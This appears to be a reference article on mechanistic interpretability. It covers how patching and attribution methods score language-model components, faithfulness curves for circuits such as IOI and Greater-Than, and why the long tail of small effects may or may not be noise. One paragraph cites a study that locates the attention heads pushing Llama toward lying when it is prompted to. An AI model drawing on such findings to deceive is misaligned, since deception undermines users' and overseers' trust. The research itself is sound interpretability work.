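# Long tails of small causal effects in language-model components

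## How a component's effect on a behavior is measured

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In language models, researchers usually choose one narrow behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, then switch off or swap single parts of the model and record how much the behavior changes. A few parts have large effects, while thousands of others have tiny effects that still add up. These small effects form a long tail, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects anything the model really computes, partly because of how the effects are measured.

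### The transformer as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that serves as the field's standard specimen). Every layer then computes updates from the current vectors and adds them on. The vector at a given token, as it accumulates these updates, is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

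r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and converts it into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the more probable that token is as the next one.

An attention block is a sum of heads, with 12 per layer and 144 in total in GPT-2 small. Each head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the tokens so far and adding a transformed mix of their vectors to the stream at the current token. An MLP block acts on one position at a time and is a sum of neurons, with 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream.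 Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on versions of GPT-2 small, with about 32 features active on an average token.

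An edge is the connection from one part to a later one. Each head or MLP block takes in the sum of all earlier outputs, so every earlier part has an edge to every later part, and the number of edges grows quickly as parts are added. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. Each head takes three inputs (the query and key, which set its attention weights, and the value, which it copies). Counting these inputs separately gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final logits. "Component" below means any part with its own score, whether head, neuron, feature, weight or edge.

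Because the final stream is a sum, a logit splits into one signed number per component. The sign shows whether the component pushes toward or away from the token. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) defines a neuron's contribution as its activation times the overlap between its fixed vector and the token's output direction. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same method to newer models, Qwen and SmolLM3. The summed contributions matched each model's margin between two candidate answers with a mean error below 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm). In a test that swapped the two answer classes, the margin changed by −1.33. A band of heads in the last six layers contributed −1.12 to that change and a set of earlier heads −0.36, while the late MLP blocks opposed it with +0.25.

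This method measures only a component's direct contribution to the answer. It assigns almost no effect to a head that influences the answer only by changing where a later head attends, so finding such a head requires an intervention.

### Patching one component

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual test case, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

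The experimenter pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a single detail. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and turns the logit difference negative. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, then takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every component's activation.
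2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

Suppose the clean run gives +3.5, the corrupted run gives −3.5, and the corrupted run with one head patched gives −2.1. The patch recovers 1.4 of the 7.0 points between the clean and corrupted runs, so the head's normalized effect is 0.2.

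Both prompts in the matched pair are in English, call for a name and contain the same two names, so the parts of the model that handle those facts behave alike in the two runs and cancel out. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that this is also a limitation, because patching isolates how the model picks between the names and doesn't show how it predicts that a name comes next. To score the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

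Writing clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. One can also write corrupted values into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, each shows a full effect in the sufficiency test and none in the necessity test. If the job needs both heads, these results are reversed.

### Scoring every component at once

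Exact patching needs one forward pass per component per prompt. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million passes, and GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards.

Nanda's attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. It treats the model as a straight line in the neighborhood of one run, so that

effect of patching ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

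where the gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that activation changes. If an activation is 0.4 on the corrupted prompt and 1.0 on the clean one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.3. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, yields the gradients for all activations together. The whole job therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. For GPT-2 XL, with every head patched at every position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda puts the saving at roughly 30,000-fold. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, carried the idea over to edges under the name edge attribution patching, or EAP.

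A gradient at one point can mislead. If the response has flattened out at the clean value, the slope there is near zero and so is the score, even though moving all the way to the corrupted value would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from earlier work on attributing outputs to inputs, called integrated gradients. They blend the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, take the gradient at each blend and average:

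score of edge u→v = (difference in u's output) × (1/m) Σ gradient at v, for inputs z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), k = 1 … m

Here z stands for the token vectors of the clean prompt and z′ for those of the corrupted one. With the chosen m = 5 steps, the method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as long as plain EAP but still needs very little compute. On *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), a variant of EAP-IG scored best on average. On some tasks it beat exact patching of single edges, which had to run on fewer examples. Arora and colleagues use a newer method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear substitutes during a single backward pass, and they report that it outranks the other attribution methods on the same benchmark. Another newer method, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), learns its scores by training. EAP-IG remains the common choice for edges, though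 its scores are estimates and can differ from the true patching effects.

### Keeping a set of components

A score ranks a component. To find out whether the top of the ranking explains the behavior, researchers keep the top k components, overwrite all the others with their corrupted values, and run the clean prompt through what is left. The kept set is the circuit. Elimadi writes its faithfulness, with Y for the logit difference, as

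F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt))

F is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 when it matches the intact one. Hanna and colleagues corrupt IOI prompts by putting in a third name. They measured 3.80 for GPT-2 small on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit that reaches 3.20 has a faithfulness of 0.84. Repeating the test with increasing k gives the faithfulness curve. Mueller and colleagues sample the curve at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them.

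Components are normally ranked by absolute score, so one that strongly opposes the right answer enters the circuit early. Hanna and colleagues concede that using only positive scores would give a better-performing circuit, but it would leave out part of what the model does. Mueller and colleagues treat performing well and matching the model as two legitimate aims and measure them separately. The area under the curve measures how well a method finds the components that help, and the area between the curve and the line F = 1 measures how far circuits are from matching the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same two measures.

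A toy model with five components shows how the curve behaves. Its logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The components' effects are assumed to add exactly, though in real models they add only roughly.

| Component, by absolute score | Contribution | F once it is in the circuit | Running share of absolute mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | 0.75 | 47% |
| B | +1.8 | 1.20 | 75% |
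| C | −1.2 | 0.90 | 94% |
| D | +0.3 | 0.975 | 98% |
| E | +0.1 | 1.00 | 100% |

With only A and B, the circuit produces 4.8 and F is 1.20. This exceeds the full model's output because the circuit does not yet include C, whose contribution is negative. Adding C lowers F to 0.90, and adding D and E brings it to 1. If the components were ranked by signed score, C would come last, and F would rise to 1.30 before dropping to 1. The contributions have a net mass of 4.0, a positive mass of 5.2 and an absolute mass of 6.4.

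How much of the behavior A and B account for depends on the measure. They hold 75 percent of the absolute attribution mass, but keeping only them gives a faithfulness of 120 percent. A third measure is the damage from removing them and leaving everything else in place. In a purely additive model this damage equals their faithfulness, here 120 percent, but real components react to one another. If D raises its contribution from 0.3 to 2.7 once A and B are gone, the logit difference falls only to 1.6 and the damage is 60 percent.

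Researchers describe all of these numbers as the share of a behavior that a set of components "explains", so readers need to check which one is meant. Arora and colleagues report both the second and the third, calling them faithfulness and completeness. They define completeness as how much of the behavior remains when the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Oskin obtained three different counts for the same predictions in a model built like GPT-2 small. Fifty-three components carry 90 percent of a prediction by net mass. Removing 13 is enough to change the answer, and 8 are enough to produce it when every other neuron and attention channel (one coordinate within a head) at that position is set to zero.

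D's reaction in the example is self-repair, in which the remaining components partly compensate for one that is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads that write the name in GPT-2 small changes a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

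Ablating, or removing, a component means replacing its output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses where no matched second prompt exists. But later layers may depend on the constant part of a component's output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They preferred the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies. Patching in the component's output from the corrupted prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts in a pair. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in a coding task, patching missed the part of the circuit that copied a variable name because both prompts in a pair shared that name, and that ablation with averages gave more complete circuits.

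### The 2022 IOI circuit

Much of this vocabulary developed around Wang and colleagues' analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small. They traced the behavior backward from the logits, largely by hand, and identified 26 attention heads in seven named roles. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) use this signal to steer attention away from "John", so the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers have the opposite effect, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the team knocked out all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, which led them to discover eight backup name movers.

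When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 percent. That figure is not directly comparable with F(k) on edges, because the experiment left all the MLP blocks intact and did not set a corrupted baseline to zero. The circuit also failed the paper's hardest test, a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some of these sets produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. Effects within the circuit were uneven, with some heads adding little more than 1 percent of the logit difference. The circuit covers 1.1 percent of the model's combinations of head and token position. The missing 13 percent of the logit difference is the net effect of the other 98.9 percent, to which the paper does not assign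 a role.

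## How many components each level of faithfulness takes

The 2022 IOI circuit fell 13 percent short of the full model's logit difference. Later studies scored edges automatically and measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes, which shows how many more components it takes to close a gap like that.

### IOI in GPT-2 small

Elimadi tested IOI circuits of sixteen sizes, from a single edge to all 32,491. The model was a GPT-2 small trained normally on another billion tokens, as the control for adversarially trained versions. It gave the right name on 99.6 percent of prompts. Elimadi scored its edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and swapped the two names to make the corrupted inputs.

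| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | −0.46 |
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 |

Faithfulness reaches 70 percent with 512 edges, 85 percent with 1,000, 90 percent with 4,000, and 95 percent with 16,000, which is about half the model's edges. These counts are upper bounds because the tested sizes are widely spaced. For instance, faithfulness passes 95 percent somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, but Elimadi tested no sizes in between.

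After about 1,000 edges, each further point of faithfulness takes many more edges. The 488 edges just before that mark add 14 points, while the 7,000 after it add only 4. The next 8,000 edges add 7 points, and the last 16,491 add 2. The gain per edge therefore does not fall steadily along this model's tail. Cancellation may explain the flat stretch, because the ranking uses absolute scores and so mixes supporting and opposing edges, and faithfulness stays level where they balance.

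At the start of the curve, circuits of up to 64 edges do worse than the fully corrupted model, with a low of −1.08 at 32 edges. Elimadi suspects that edges with negative effects cause this. The top-ranked edges also aren't necessarily connected to one another, and a selection rule that kept every circuit connected gave better curves overall.

A second control model, trained on a different body of web text, needed as many edges as the first to reach 85 and 90 percent faithfulness, but a different number, 8,000, to reach 95 percent. The large increase in edges between 90 and 95 percent therefore occurs in more than one training run, though its size varies.

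Elimadi also counted SAE features in the residual stream entering block 8 of the first control model. On IOI prompts, 1,612 features were active at the positions that matter for the task. The top 48 account for 50 percent of the absolute attribution, the top 193 for 80 percent and the top 343 for 90 percent. On average, each feature in the top 48 accounts for about 1 percent of the total, and each of the 1,269 features outside the top 343 accounts for less than 0.01 percent. The counts barely changed when Elimadi retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, with 363 and 341 features then accounting for 90 percent of the attribution.

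These figures are shares of estimated attribution, not measures of faithfulness. Elimadi checked the top 100 features with real ablations, removing each in turn and measuring how much the model's whole next-token distribution shifted. A few features dominated even in this group, where the mean shift was roughly five to twelve times the median, depending on the autoencoder.

### Larger models

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose graph has 386,713 edges. They looked for a separate circuit for each question in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Ordinary faithfulness is unstable on single questions, because the clean and corrupted scores can lie close together. On one marketing question the two scores differed by only 0.12, and a 5,000-edge circuit came out with a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and Barez therefore defined a bounded score,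 normalized deviation faithfulness. In terms of ordinary faithfulness F it is

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1)

Circuits with F = 0.8 and F = 1.2 both score 0.8, and a circuit with F below 0 or above 2 scores 0.

On this score, circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the model, average about 0.6. Wu and Barez found them by having another language model write nine paraphrases of each question, running EAP-IG on all ten versions, testing the ten resulting circuits on the original question and keeping the best. EAP-IG on the original question alone needs about 200,000 edges, or 52 percent of the model, to reach 0.6. On astronomy questions, it needs about 100,000 edges just to beat a random selection. The edge count from any one search method is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that would reach the same score.

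The 5,000-edge figure may look better than it should, because the procedure picks whichever circuit agrees best with the model on one question. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on a single input while computing a very different function on other inputs. Adding edges can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall while worsening the match on that input. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits from the prompt and its substitutes with a circuit for the whole task. All of them shared 66 edges, which is some evidence against pure coincidence.

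Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters have far bigger graphs than GPT-2 small. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B predict gendered words, such as "she" after "The woman is nice, isn't". They tried circuits of 10,000 edges, 20,000, 30,000 and so on, looking for the smallest that recovered 80 percent of the model's performance. They describe the resulting circuits as quite small, because 10,000 edges are under 1 percent of the graph and 100,000 are under 7 percent. But 10,000 edges, the smallest size they tried, would be nearly a third of GPT-2 small's whole graph.

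### Where the usual thresholds stop

Faithfulness targets of 80 or 85 percent are common. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used 80 percent for the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes. They considered this threshold high enough to capture most of the mechanisms involved. Their search began with circuits of at most 5 percent of a model's edges.

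On Elimadi's curve, faithfulness reaches both 80 and 85 percent within the first 1,000 edges, about 3 percent of the model and within that 5 percent window. Reaching 90 percent may take up to 12 percent of the edges. A researcher who stopped at 85 percent would report a small circuit and not see how many more edges higher faithfulness requires. Raising the target from 85 to 95 percent would make the circuit at least eight times larger, wherever between the tested sizes each target is reached.

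Other studies fix the size instead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives many of its results at 5 percent of edges. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, ranked the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how far each one pushes an honest answer toward a lie. They then patched the top heads together, using activations from runs in which they prompted the model to lie. A handful of heads recovered most of the effect, while the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Their curve ends at 30 of the model's 1,024 heads. Stopping there makes sense for finding the main heads, but it doesn't show how many more are needed to recover the rest of the effect.

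The area scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark average over circuit sizes, so they need no threshold. The benchmark took its faithfulness ratio from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. With EAP-IG, the area between the curve and F = 1 is 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B. It rises to 0.14 when Llama answers simple multiple-choice questions about an object's color, and to 0.22 on the harder part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Random edges score about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.74 on the hard ARC questions.

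The area can be small even when the tail is long, because the horizontal axis shows the share of edges on a linear scale and the steep first 3 percent takes up only 3 percent of the width. Elimadi's printed values give an area of about 0.06 by the same calculation, which looks close to perfect even though the circuit needs up to half the model to reach 95 percent faithfulness. The larger area of 0.22 for the science questions is an average distance of 22 points from 1 across all sizes. A curve can hardly average that distance unless it stays well away from 1 long after the first few percent of edges.

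### Twenty edges that the behavior cannot do without

Removing components can suggest a much smaller mechanism than keeping them does. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models complete passive sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They scored each model by taking the average logit of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracting the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and grouped all edges between the same two components, so their counts are not comparable with Elimadi's.

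Circuits that reach 85 percent faithfulness contain 1,342 groups in GPT-2 small, 4,992 in Gemma 3 4B, 12,017 in Qwen 3 4B and 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B. These circuits make up 1.74 percent of the graph in Qwen and between 7 and 13 percent in the others. Yet when Punzo and colleagues corrupted only the 20 top-ranked groups, faithfulness dropped to between 0.01 and 0.06 in all four models.

Among the groups ranked 21 to 200, no block of 20 consecutive ranks was nearly as indispensable as the top 20. Removing the most harmful block left faithfulness at 0.58 in Qwen and at about 0.70 to 0.74 in the other models, so losing 20 of these groups can still remove a quarter or more of the behavior.

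The 20 connections do not perform the task on their own. One of the highest-scoring ones goes from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which writes little toward the answer and appears to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Corrupting this connection disrupts whatever later components compute from it, but keeping only this connection leaves out the components that use the information to choose a noun. The same mechanism can therefore have a short list of necessary connections and a long list of sufficient ones, and the damage from removing the leading components doesn't show how long the tail is.

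### A behavior with no leading components

For IOI and animacy, the top-ranked components stand out from the rest. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found no such group when Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose between an option with short-term benefits and one with long-term benefits. They used EAP-IG to score how much individual attention heads and MLP neurons contributed to the choice.

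Rios-Sialer and colleagues find that no component holds as much as 1 percent of the total attribution, and in one of their breakdowns the top component holds less than 0.1 percent. The median is far lower still. In Elimadi's count of SAE features, the top 48 average about 1 percent each, though features and neurons are different units. The distribution of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' scores fits neither a power law nor an exponential, two common shapes for a long tail, and has no gap or bend that would justify a particular cutoff. They conclude that choosing a top k is inherently noisy here, and that some selected components may be statistical artifacts. They use the scores only to narrow the search to layers 21 to 35, a region that stands out at any cutoff.

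The same behavior looks much more concentrated when the units are larger. In a separate experiment on 71 prompt pairs, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched whole attention and MLP blocks, and four blocks accounted for most of the effect. The attention block of layer 24 had the highest disruption score, about 0.56. This experiment used different prompts and exact patching instead of gradient estimates, so the difference can't be attributed to unit size alone. Still, it shows that whether a behavior counts as diffuse depends on the level of detail, and a block with a large effect may contain thousands of neurons with tiny effects.

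### Comparing tasks and models

Elimadi ran a second task, Greater-Than, on the same GPT-2 small control model. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" calls for a two-digit number above 32. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus the total probability of invalid ones. The table lists this curve with the others that have printed counts.

| Study | Model and behavior | Unit | Level reached | Number kept |
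|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimadi | GPT-2 small, IOI | edges | 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| | | | 95% | 16,000 (49%) |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | edges | 85% | 128 (0.4%) |
| | | | 95% | 8,000 (25%) |
| Wu and Barez | Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | edges | NDF of 0.6, best of ten | 5,000 (1.3%) |
| | | | NDF of 0.6, plain EAP-IG | 200,000 (52%) |
| Punzo and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B, animacy | edge groups | 85% | 12,017 (1.7%) |

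In both of Elimadi's tasks, going from 85 to 95 percent faithfulness takes many times more edges than reaching 85 percent. The early part of the curve differs much more from task to task. In the same model, Greater-Than reaches 85 percent with 128 edges, about an eighth as many as IOI, and its curve never drops below zero. It needs 8,000 edges to reach 95 percent, so its tail is at least as long in proportion as IOI's. The 95 percent results for both tasks come from a model with 124 million parameters, so it remains open whether larger models have equally long tails.

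The exact number of edges at which a circuit reaches a faithfulness target deserves little weight, because faithfulness can fall as edges are added. On Greater-Than, it is 0.94 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.87 at 4,000 and climbs to 0.97 at 8,000. With a target of 0.94, the circuit would have had 2,000 edges instead of 8,000. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that averages over many inputs should rise more steadily than results on one input, but Elimadi's average over 200 prompts still has this dip.

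Results for the same task also differ between laboratories. Wu and Barez report that a 1,000-edge IOI circuit recovers roughly 65 percent of GPT-2 small's performance, while Elimadi measured 87 percent. Elimadi's version of the model had extra training, and the two studies used different numbers of EAP-IG steps. Component counts are therefore best compared within one study, where the model, prompts and scoring method stay the same.

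Larger models tend to need more components to reach a given level of faithfulness. Tigges and colleagues counted the attention heads and MLP blocks in circuits that were 80 percent faithful, using Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for predicting gendered pronouns to 0.9 for Greater-Than. A larger circuit can still be a smaller share of its model. Of the four animacy circuits, Qwen's has the second most connections but is the smallest as a percentage of the graph, because Qwen has by far the most connections overall.

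## Why the last few percent is expensive: the arithmetic of ranked effects

Recovering the last few percent of a behavior takes many components partly because the largest effects are added to a circuit first, which leaves only the smallest ones. How many components are needed depends on how quickly effects shrink with rank.

In the simplest model, every effect is positive, effects add exactly and the ranking is correct. Faithfulness after k components is then the sum of the k largest effects divided by the sum of all effects. The missing share, m, is one minus faithfulness. Raising a circuit's faithfulness from 90 to 95 percent halves m, from 0.10 to 0.05.

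### How fast effects shrink with rank

Suppose each effect is a fixed percentage smaller than the one before it, so that the k-th effect is proportional to e^(−k/t). The missing share after k components is then also e^(−k/t), which gives

k = t ln(1/m)

Under exponential decay, covering the last few percent takes relatively few additional components, because each halving of the missing share m adds the same number, t ln 2, or about 0.69t. With t = 100, going from 90 to 95 percent takes about 69 more components, as does going from 95 to 97.5 percent.

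A power law declines more slowly. The k-th effect is proportional to k^(−s), so the 200th effect is the same fraction of the 100th as the 20th is of the 10th. If s is above 1, the effects beyond rank k add up to roughly a constant times k^(−(s−1)), and therefore

k ∝ m^(−1/(s−1))

Halving m now multiplies the count by 2 at s = 2 and by 4 at s = 1.5, instead of adding to it. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011), which studies when a few large entries can approximate a long list of numbers, gives a bound with the same rate. If the k-th largest entry is at most R·k^(−s) for every k, the entries outside the top k add up to at most R·k^(−(s−1))/(s−1).

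| Decline with rank | Components for 90% | for 95% | for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, t = 100 | 231 | 300 | 461 |
| Power law, s = 2 | 6 | 12 | 61 |
| Power law, s = 1.5 | 59 | 234 | 5,861 |

The absolute counts depend on the chosen t and s, so the growth along each row matters more. Going from 90 to 99 percent doubles the count under exponential decay, but multiplies it by about 10 at s = 2 and about 100 at s = 1.5.

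In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying many independent positive factors tends to produce this shape, which makes it a natural guess for an effect that passes through several layers, each of which scales it up or down. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a roughly lognormal spread in how strongly single weights affect a small model's output. The top fraction p of a lognormal list holds a share

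Φ(σ − z)

of the total. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability p. The formula follows from weighting each component by its effect, which moves the bell curve of log-effects up by σ standard deviations.

At σ = 2, the top 2.3 percent of components account for half the total effect. Reaching 90 percent of the total takes 24 percent of the components, 95 percent takes 36 percent, and 99 percent takes 63 percent. A larger σ concentrates the effect in fewer components. At σ = 3, reaching 90 percent takes only 4 percent of the components, and 99 percent takes 25 percent. These are fractions of the list, so doubling its length at the same σ doubles the number of components needed at every level.

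### A lognormal check on the SAE features

In Elimadi's feature counts for IOI, 48, 193 and 343 of the 1,612 features account for 50, 80 and 90 percent of the absolute attribution. As a rough test, solving the lognormal formula for σ at each level gives 1.88, 2.02 and 2.08. The calculation is this reference's own; Elimadi does not fit a distribution to the counts.

The three values of σ would be identical if the list were exactly lognormal. They are close, and the other shapes fit much worse. If each curve is matched to the first count, an exponential would reach 90 percent with 160 features, a lognormal with about 440, and a power law over 1,612 features with about 850. Elimadi counted 343. The upward drift in σ means that the smallest features are even smaller than a single lognormal would make them. With σ = 2, 99 percent of the attribution would take about 1,000 features, and the drift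 suggests that the true number is somewhat lower.

In the same calculation, σ also drifts upward for the features active on Greater-Than, from 1.96 to 2.28, and for IOI in Elimadi's adversarially trained model, from 1.80 to 2.02.

The weights that Turner, Wu and Batson studied fit the formula better. They estimated each weight's helpfulness, meaning how much the model's prediction error rises without that weight, and found positive values for 47.6 percent of a sample. They estimate that 2.43 percent of all weights account for 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. These groups make up 5.1 and 28.6 percent of the helpful weights, which gives σ = 2.92 and 2.89. However, two points aren't enough to establish a distribution, and the 47.6 percent includes weights whose helpfulness is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

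### What a list of pure noise would look like

A list of random numbers also has a few large entries and many small ones. Suppose no component has any real effect and every score is an independent draw from the same bell curve around zero. Sorted by absolute size, the top fraction p of such a list holds

exp(−z²/2)

of the absolute mass, where z is now the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p/2, since large scores can have either sign. This is a special case of a formula that Gribonval and colleagues prove for independent draws from almost any distribution. They also work out the Laplace distribution, whose extreme values are more common than a bell curve's. There the top fraction p holds p(1 + ln(1/p)).

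| Scores | Fraction of components for 50% of absolute mass | for 90% | for 95% | for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimadi's IOI features | 3% | 21% | not reported | not reported |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2% | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| Laplace noise | 19% | 59% | 70% | 86% |
| Gaussian noise | 24% | 65% | 75% | 89% |

If the scores were Gaussian noise, the top 10 percent of components would hold 26 percent of the total absolute score, and the smallest 35 percent would hold the last 10 percent. Finding that thousands of small scores make up the last few percent is therefore no evidence that those components compute anything.

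Strong concentration is more informative. Elimadi's features reach half the attribution with an eighth as many features as Gaussian noise would need, so noise of equal size on every feature can't explain the whole list. It also can't explain everything below the leading features. If the top 48 were real and the other 1,564 were Gaussian noise, reaching 90 percent would take about 840 features instead of 343. Even after rank 193, the next 150 features hold half of the remaining attribution, while Gaussian noise would give them about 27 percent. The counts stop at rank 343, so they can't rule out that the last 10 percent of the attribution is entirely noise.

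This argument assumes that every feature is equally noisy, which is unlikely. A feature that is active on only a few prompts has a small average score and probably a small error too. If the noise levels were lognormal and varied by a typical factor of six, then even with no real effects, about 3 percent of features would hold half the mass and 25 percent would hold 90 percent, close to what Elimadi found. Concentration therefore rules out equal noise as the explanation, but repeated measurements or an intervention are needed to rule out unequal noise. Such an intervention exists for edges. If the edge ranking were noise, its top 1,000 edges would be a random selection, which would not be expected to restore 87 percent of the IOI behavior as Elimadi's top 1,000 do.

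Oskin's contributions are much less concentrated. At the median, reaching 90 percent of the absolute mass takes 23,971 of the 46,080 neurons and attention channels, or 52 percent, which is closer to the noise models than to Elimadi's features. Oskin computes these contributions exactly from the model's activations instead of estimating them, so measurement error can't be the cause of the low concentration. Real terms can look like noise simply because their sizes vary about as much as random numbers do.

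### Fitting a power law to the edge counts

On Elimadi's IOI curve, going from 90 to 95 percent halves the missing share and quadruples the number of edges, from 4,000 to 16,000. That would imply s = 1.5.

That value is a rough estimate. The tested sizes are so far apart that the true count could grow by any factor from 2 to 8, which puts s anywhere from 1.3 to 2. The measured faithfulness at 16,000 edges is also 0.98, well above the target. If we use the measured values instead of the targets, the missing share falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and s is about 2.2.

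Nor does one exponent describe the curve as a whole. Each pair of neighboring sizes gives its own value:

| Step in edges | Missing share | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.27 to 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.13 to 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.11 to 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.10 to 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.09 to 0.02 | 3.2 |

A power law with s = 1.5 that held from the first rank would also reach 90 percent with 59 edges, not 4,000, so at best the exponent describes growth within the tail.

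These problems are familiar from other fields. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and that the departures are usually among the smaller values, which here make up the tail. Newman also generated a million numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes. The fit gave an exponent of 2.26 ± 0.02. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) adds that even an accurate fit of this kind does not show whether the data follow a power law. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that lognormal data can look like a power law over part of their range. By the standards of any of these works, two thresholds on a coarse grid are far too little evidence for a power law, so s = 1.5 is best read as shorthand for "halving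 the gap took about four times as many edges."

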